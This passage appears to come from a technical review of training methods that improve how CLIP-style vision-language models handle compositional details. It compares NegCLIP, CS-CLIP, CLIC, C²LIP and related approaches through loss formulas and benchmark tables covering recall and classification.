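L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ κ(vᵢ, tᵢ) / (Σⱼ κ(vᵢ, tⱼ) + Σⱼ κ(vᵢ, t̃ⱼ)) ]

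κ(v, t) = exp(v · t / τ)

Here B is the number of pairs in the batch, vᵢ is the vector of image i, tᵢ is the vector of its caption, and t̃ⱼ is the vector of the false copy of caption j. CLIP multiplies its scores by 1/τ. CLIP's loss lacks the second sum in the denominator, so NegCLIP compares each image with twice as many captions. The text-to-image half of the loss is the same as in CLIP and contains no false images.

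For the photograph of the boy with the kite, the false copy might be "A kite flies a boy in a park". With the scores from the earlier trumpet example, adding this copy raises the loss from almost zero to 0.80. Training pushes down each wrong caption's score in proportion to the probability the model gives that caption, so nearly all of the push falls on the false copy. Once the false copy scores 0.05 below the true caption, it gets less than 1 percent of the probability, and further training has little effect on it.

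Measuring what false captions add requires comparing NegCLIP with a CLIP model that was trained further on MS-COCO without them, and Kargi and colleagues trained such a model. The recall figures in the table are averages over MS-COCO and Flickr8k, a smaller photograph collection. The classification figures are averages over seven datasets, where the task is to choose the class name that best fits an image.

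| | CLIP | CLIP, further trained on MS-COCO | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-truth accuracy | 34.0% | 43.8% | 53.8% |
| Half-truth accuracy, relations only | 27.8% | 25.1% | 45.5% |
| R@1, image to text | 62.7% | 71.7% | 65.9% |
| R@1, text to image | 45.2% | 56.7% | 52.7% |
| Classification | 63.6% | 62.0% | 58.2% |

(Kargi and colleagues label the two directions of search the other way round, but their figures for CLIP match Park and colleagues' only if the labels are swapped.)

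NegCLIP finds more correct items than CLIP, but ordinary training on the same collection would have found even more. The false captions may not explain the whole shortfall, because NegCLIP is a published model with its own training settings. When Kargi and colleagues added the same kind of false captions to one of their own training runs, image-to-text R@1 fell only from 71.3 to 70.9 percent. Classification fell from 61.8 to 59.6 percent, so the evidence of harm looks stronger there.

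NegCLIP's gain over CLIP is also limited to familiar material. In Pham and colleagues' tests, NegCLIP's R@5 on MS-COCO is 73.9 percent, compared with 65.4 percent for CLIP. On DOCCI and ImageInWords, two collections with long, detailed descriptions, NegCLIP scores two to three points lower than CLIP.

### Pushing damaged copies away

Park and colleagues propose a remedy for the failures they found with RoCOCO. They trained the base version of BLIP as its developers had, but with two extra losses, a semantic contrastive loss for captions and a visual contrastive loss for images:

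L_SC = ½ [cos(f_T(c̃), f_I(x)) + cos(f_T(c̃), f_T(c))]

L_VC = ½ [cos(f_I(x̃), f_I(x)) + cos(f_I(x̃), f_T(c))]

Here f_T and f_I are the text and image encoders, c and x are a caption and its image, and c̃ and x̃ are corrupted copies of them. Lowering L_SC moves the corrupted caption away from both the image and the original caption. Lowering L_VC does the same for the corrupted image.

To corrupt a caption, the procedure selects each word with 30 percent probability. It replaces half of the selected words with random words from BERT's vocabulary and deletes the other half. It also corrupts an image with 50 percent probability, using another image from the batch and the same method as the benchmark.

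With Rand-voca captions in the gallery, the new losses raised BLIP's R@1 from 48.4 to 68.2 percent and lowered the share of queries where an altered caption ranked first (RSMS) from 44.1 to 17.5 percent. Adding the visual loss further improved image-to-text search, even though that search involves no mixed images. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that more robust image vectors also improve the match with text.

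But Rand-voca also draws its words from BERT's vocabulary. Park and colleagues themselves attribute the large gain to this overlap. A model could achieve it by learning that a caption with a strange word in it is usually wrong, without checking the word against the picture. The other replacement rules are a better guide, because their words are mostly ordinary ones. These were the untreated model's results:

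| Captions added to the gallery | R@1 | RSMS |
|---|---|---|
| Rand-voca | 48.4% | 44.1% |
| Diff-concept | 57.3% | 34.1% |
| Same-concept | 59.3% | 31.4% |
| Danger | 67.8% | 18.9% |

Training raised BLIP's R@1 on Rand-voca to nine points above the Same-concept figure of about 59 percent. Removing only the model's extra weakness to random words would have brought the two figures level, so the model either detects wrong words better in general or penalises strange ones. Same-concept captions could separate these explanations, since "rope" is no stranger than "umbrella". Park and colleagues report improvements in both directions of search, but highlight the size of the gain on Rand-voca.

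The two losses could also make a model oversensitive. NegCLIP's loss has little effect once the true caption scores well above the others, whereas these losses keep rewarding greater distance. Some of the corrupted captions are also still true. By the stated probabilities, about 17 percent of ten-word captions lose at least one word and gain none, and a shortened caption such as "boy flies kite in a park" still fits the photograph. RoCOCO cannot detect this oversensitivity because it contains no correct rewordings.

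Retraining may also have hurt ordinary recall. The retrained model's ordinary R@1 should be at least 68.2 percent, its score on the altered gallery, because adding wrong captions to a gallery can't raise R@1. BLIP started at 81.9 percent, so ordinary search could have become considerably worse despite the gain on the altered gallery.

### Training on parts of a caption

Because training on whole captions lets a model ignore some details, Kargi and colleagues developed CS-CLIP, short for Component-Supervised CLIP, which also trains on small parts of captions. Qwen3-8B extracts entities (noun phrases) and relations from the training captions and writes a wrong version of each, as it did for the half-truth test. The image then has to score higher with the correct part than with the wrong one and with parts of other captions:

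L_part = −log [ κ(v, u) / (Σⱼ κ(v, uⱼ) + κ(v, ũ)) ]

Here v is the image's vector, u is the vector of the correct part, and ũ is the vector of its wrong version. The sum covers the parts drawn from all captions in the batch. A second term matches each part to the right image. CS-CLIP adds this loss, with a weight of 0.5, to NegCLIP's loss on whole captions. The trained model computes its scores exactly as CLIP does, so searching takes no longer.

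On the main half-truth test, CS-CLIP scores the correct short description higher than the one with a wrong detail in 76.4 percent of cases, compared with 53.8 percent for NegCLIP. Most of the improvement comes from relations, where CS-CLIP reaches 79.2 percent and NegCLIP reaches 45.5 percent.

CS-CLIP is trained and tested on foils made by the same procedure, which raises the same worry as Park and colleagues' random words. Its accuracy falls to 67.2 percent when Mistral writes the test foils. But a version trained on Mistral's foils does worse on that test than the version trained on Qwen's, so familiarity with one language model's wording can't be the main explanation. Both versions have, however, seen many one-change edits of the kind the test uses.

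On images from CC3M, CS-CLIP scores 66.2 percent, slightly below the 67.5 percent of FSC-CLIP, which was trained on that collection. A model can pass the half-truth test simply by preferring short texts, so Kargi and colleagues also count how often the description with a true addition scores highest, the short description second and the half-truth lowest. Random scores would produce this order in one case out of six.

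| | Half-truth accuracy, CC3M | All three in the right order, CC3M |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 36.1% | 24.5% |
| NegCLIP | 55.3% | 29.1% |
| FSC-CLIP, trained on CC3M | 67.5% | 26.8% |
| CS-CLIP | 66.2% | 42.2% |

In about 60 percent of the cases that FSC-CLIP passes, it also fails to score the true addition above the short description. Its lead on CC3M therefore comes largely from a tendency to score descriptions lower when they include extra detail, even if that detail is true. CS-CLIP has the same fault in about 36 percent of its passes.

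The wrong versions seem to matter more than the division into parts. Without them, training on parts brings half-truth accuracy to only 47.7 percent. When Kargi and colleagues instead inserted wrong entities and relations into whole captions, accuracy was about 75 percent on the main test and 67 percent on CC3M, close to CS-CLIP's results. Both figures are weighted averages of the separate results for entities and relations, and that run used a larger batch. Wrong relations are especially important, since accuracy on relations falls from 79.2 to 40.8 percent when entities are the only parts.

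CS-CLIP's R@1 is 71.7 percent from image to text and 56.8 from text to image. Ordinary training on MS-COCO gives 71.7 and 56.7 percent, so the caption parts and wrong versions neither help nor hurt retrieval, although Kargi and colleagues present the improvement over CLIP as evidence that a better grasp of detail helps. On classification, CS-CLIP averages 59.9 percent, 3.7 points below CLIP and 2.1 below the model with ordinary training. The loss is just over one point on ImageNet, the standard classification test, but more than eight on a version of ImageNet made up of sketches.

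Some of CS-CLIP's training examples are also mislabeled, which trains it to reject correct descriptions. A vision-language model judged that 24.6 percent of a sample of 1,000 "wrong" versions fitted their images. Its judgments matched human ones in 80 percent of cases for entities but only 56 percent for relations, so the true share is uncertain.

### Several correct captions against one false one

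If a model sees only one correct wording, it can learn to favour that wording. Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, address this with CLIC, a method that gives each training image four correct captions and one false one.

CLIC joins two random images side by side. Each image comes with a description of several sentences, and the five captions are built from these:

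- the first sentence of each description, one after the other
- the same two sentences in reverse order
- two captions that each combine a later sentence from both descriptions
- a false caption, which exchanges one word between the two first sentences

The swapped words are usually the same part of speech. If one image shows a red bus and the other a white dog, the false caption might describe a white bus and a red dog. The method doesn't need a language model to write false captions. Any two images can form a pair, so the number of possible examples grows with the square of the collection's size.

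CLIC compares the false caption t̃ with each correct caption t⁽ˡ⁾ separately:

L_neg = −¼ Σₗ log [ exp(v · t⁽ˡ⁾) / (exp(v · t⁽ˡ⁾) + exp(v · t̃)) ], summed over l = 1 to 4

In NegCLIP's loss, the false caption shares a denominator with the other captions in the batch, whereas here it always affects training. The false caption has nearly the same words as the first two correct captions but often shares few with the other two, so a model that scored captions by their resemblance to the first one would do badly. Another loss pulls together the vectors of the two captions that have the same sentences in reverse order. Every second training step uses single images and the ordinary CLIP loss. Training changes only the text encoder.

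SugarCrepe++ is well suited to testing this design because each case has two correct captions. The version of CLIC trained on images from RedCaps, a collection of web images, passes 76.0 percent of cases with a replaced word, compared with 69.5 percent for CLIP, and 61.5 percent of cases with swapped words, compared with 45.7 percent. CLIC does less to improve the text vectors. In the text-only version of the test, it passes 23.1 percent of the swapped cases, slightly fewer than CLIP. These results are compatible because two correct captions can each move closer to the image without moving closer to each other.

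Studies disagree about CLIC's effect on recall. Peleg and colleagues report consistent gains, including 1.3 and 2.2 points in the two directions of search for CLIPS, an already strong model. When Kargi and colleagues tested the RedCaps version on MS-COCO, text-to-image R@1 was level with CLIP's, but image-to-text R@1 was 47.1 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for CLIP. Pham and colleagues found an R@5 on MS-COCO of 67.4 percent, almost the same as the 67.6 percent of CLIP ViT-B/16. The studies use different measures and probably different versions of CLIC, but they offer little support for a general gain in recall. Classification accuracy was almost unchanged in Kargi and colleagues' tests, at 63.3 percent for CLIC and 63.6 percent for CLIP.

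### Short phrases instead of false captions

C²LIP, which Pham and colleagues introduced in March 2026, uses no false captions. It continues the training of SigLIP on CC3M images with new, more descriptive captions. A program picks out the noun phrases, and the image has to match every phrase from its own caption and none from the others:

L_phrase = −(1/K) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ(zᵢⱼ(τ vᵢ · cⱼ + b))

K is the number of phrases in the batch, cⱼ is the vector of phrase j, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if phrase j belongs to image i and −1 if it doesn't. The function σ turns a score into a probability, and τ and b are learned numbers. Here τ multiplies the score instead of dividing it.

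Unlike a long caption, a short phrase seldom contains one word distinctive enough to identify the matching image. To match "a red couch" when other images in the batch show a blue couch or a red car, the model must use both words. Ordinary photographs therefore provide difficult comparisons. They also lead to some mistaken ones, where training treats a fitting image as a mismatch, because a phrase such as "a man" probably fits several images in the batch.

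When an encoder compresses a picture into one vector, it can lose track of which colour belongs to which object. A second loss addresses this problem. During training, it uses each phrase's vector to pick out the relevant regions of the image, then compares the phrase with those regions alone. This step adds no parameters and is not used after training. The phrase loss raises average accuracy on SugarCrepe from 81.7 to 85.3 percent, and the second loss adds only another 0.3 points.

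Pham and colleagues also gave SigLIP ordinary training on the same images and captions, which makes the effect of the method easy to isolate:

| | SigLIP, ordinary training | C²LIP |
|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe++, replaced words | 73.5% | 79.7% |
| SugarCrepe++, swapped words | 49.8% | 55.2% |
| R@5, MS-COCO | 80.3% | 82.7% |
| R@5, Flickr30K | 95.6% | 97.0% |
| R@5, DOCCI | 59.8% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet classification | 75.9% | 73.5% |

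Recall improves or stays level on all the collections Pham and colleagues tested. They attribute the drop in performance on ImageNet to vectors that describe the whole scene, because doing well on ImageNet depends on attending to the most prominent object.

### False images

Most of these methods train models with false captions, and they mainly help models choose between captions. Kargi and colleagues tested models on seven benchmarks that contain pairs of similar images as well as pairs of captions. The average group score was 27.2 percent after ordinary training on MS-COCO, 25.7 percent for NegCLIP and 27.8 percent for CS-CLIP.

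Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Perturbation and Adaptive Hard Negative Contrastive Learning for Compositional Reasoning*, tried to supply false images without producing any pictures. They take the difference between the vectors of a false and a true caption and add it to the image's vector:

v_false = v + (t_false − t_true)

If "red hat" becomes "blue hat" in the caption, the resulting vector is meant to represent the same photograph with a blue hat. This assumes that the change has the same direction in image and text vectors, which is doubtful because CLIP's two encoders represent the pairing of colours with objects along different directions. The model is also never shown an image of that scene with a blue hat. The method averages 80.4 percent on ARO, compared with 75.4 for NegCLIP and 79.7 for CE-CLIP. But ARO tests how well models choose between captions, so these scores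 are little evidence of whether they notice changes in an image.

### The methods compared

Kargi and colleagues report results for several of these models on the same tests. SugarCrepe measures whether a model rejects false captions, and SugarCrepe++ measures whether it also accepts a reworded version of the correct caption. The R@1 scores are averages over image-to-text and text-to-image search on MS-COCO and Flickr8k.

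| Model | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | R@1 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.8% | 59.7% | 54.0% | 63.6% |
| NegCLIP | 82.5% | 62.7% | 59.3% | 58.2% |
| CE-CLIP | 85.9% | 55.6% | 59.0% | 55.8% |
| CS-CLIP | 82.2% | 67.4% | 64.3% | 59.9% |
| CLIC, trained on RedCaps | 81.8% | 70.3% | 52.1% | 63.3% |

CE-CLIP scores highest on false captions alone, and NegCLIP, CS-CLIP and CLIC are almost equal. When the test adds a rewording, CLIC comes first and CE-CLIP last. CLIC's lead is more notable because SugarCrepe++ uses MS-COCO images and captions, and this version of CLIC wasn't trained on them. The difference in training data also affects the recall column, so the fair comparison for the three models trained on MS-COCO is with the 64.2 percent that ordinary training achieves.

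By these standards, NegCLIP rejects more false captions than CLIP and accepts slightly more rewordings, but simply training on MS-COCO is a better choice for anyone who can do it. CS-CLIP rejects wrong details far more often and keeps the recall of ordinary training, but it is somewhat worse at classification. CLIC is the better choice where rewordings and classification matter most, though its image-to-text recall is worth checking before adoption. For RoCOCO's losses, there is good evidence only that BLIP learned to reject edits like those in its training.

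C²LIP comes closest to succeeding on all three measures. It rejects more false captions, accepts more rewordings and has better recall than a model trained on the same data. It is weaker on the arrangement of objects, which noun phrases don't describe. C²LIP passes about 44 percent of the SugarCrepe++ cases in which the false caption swaps two objects, a figure derived from Pham and colleagues' separate results for attributes. Guessing would pass 33 percent.
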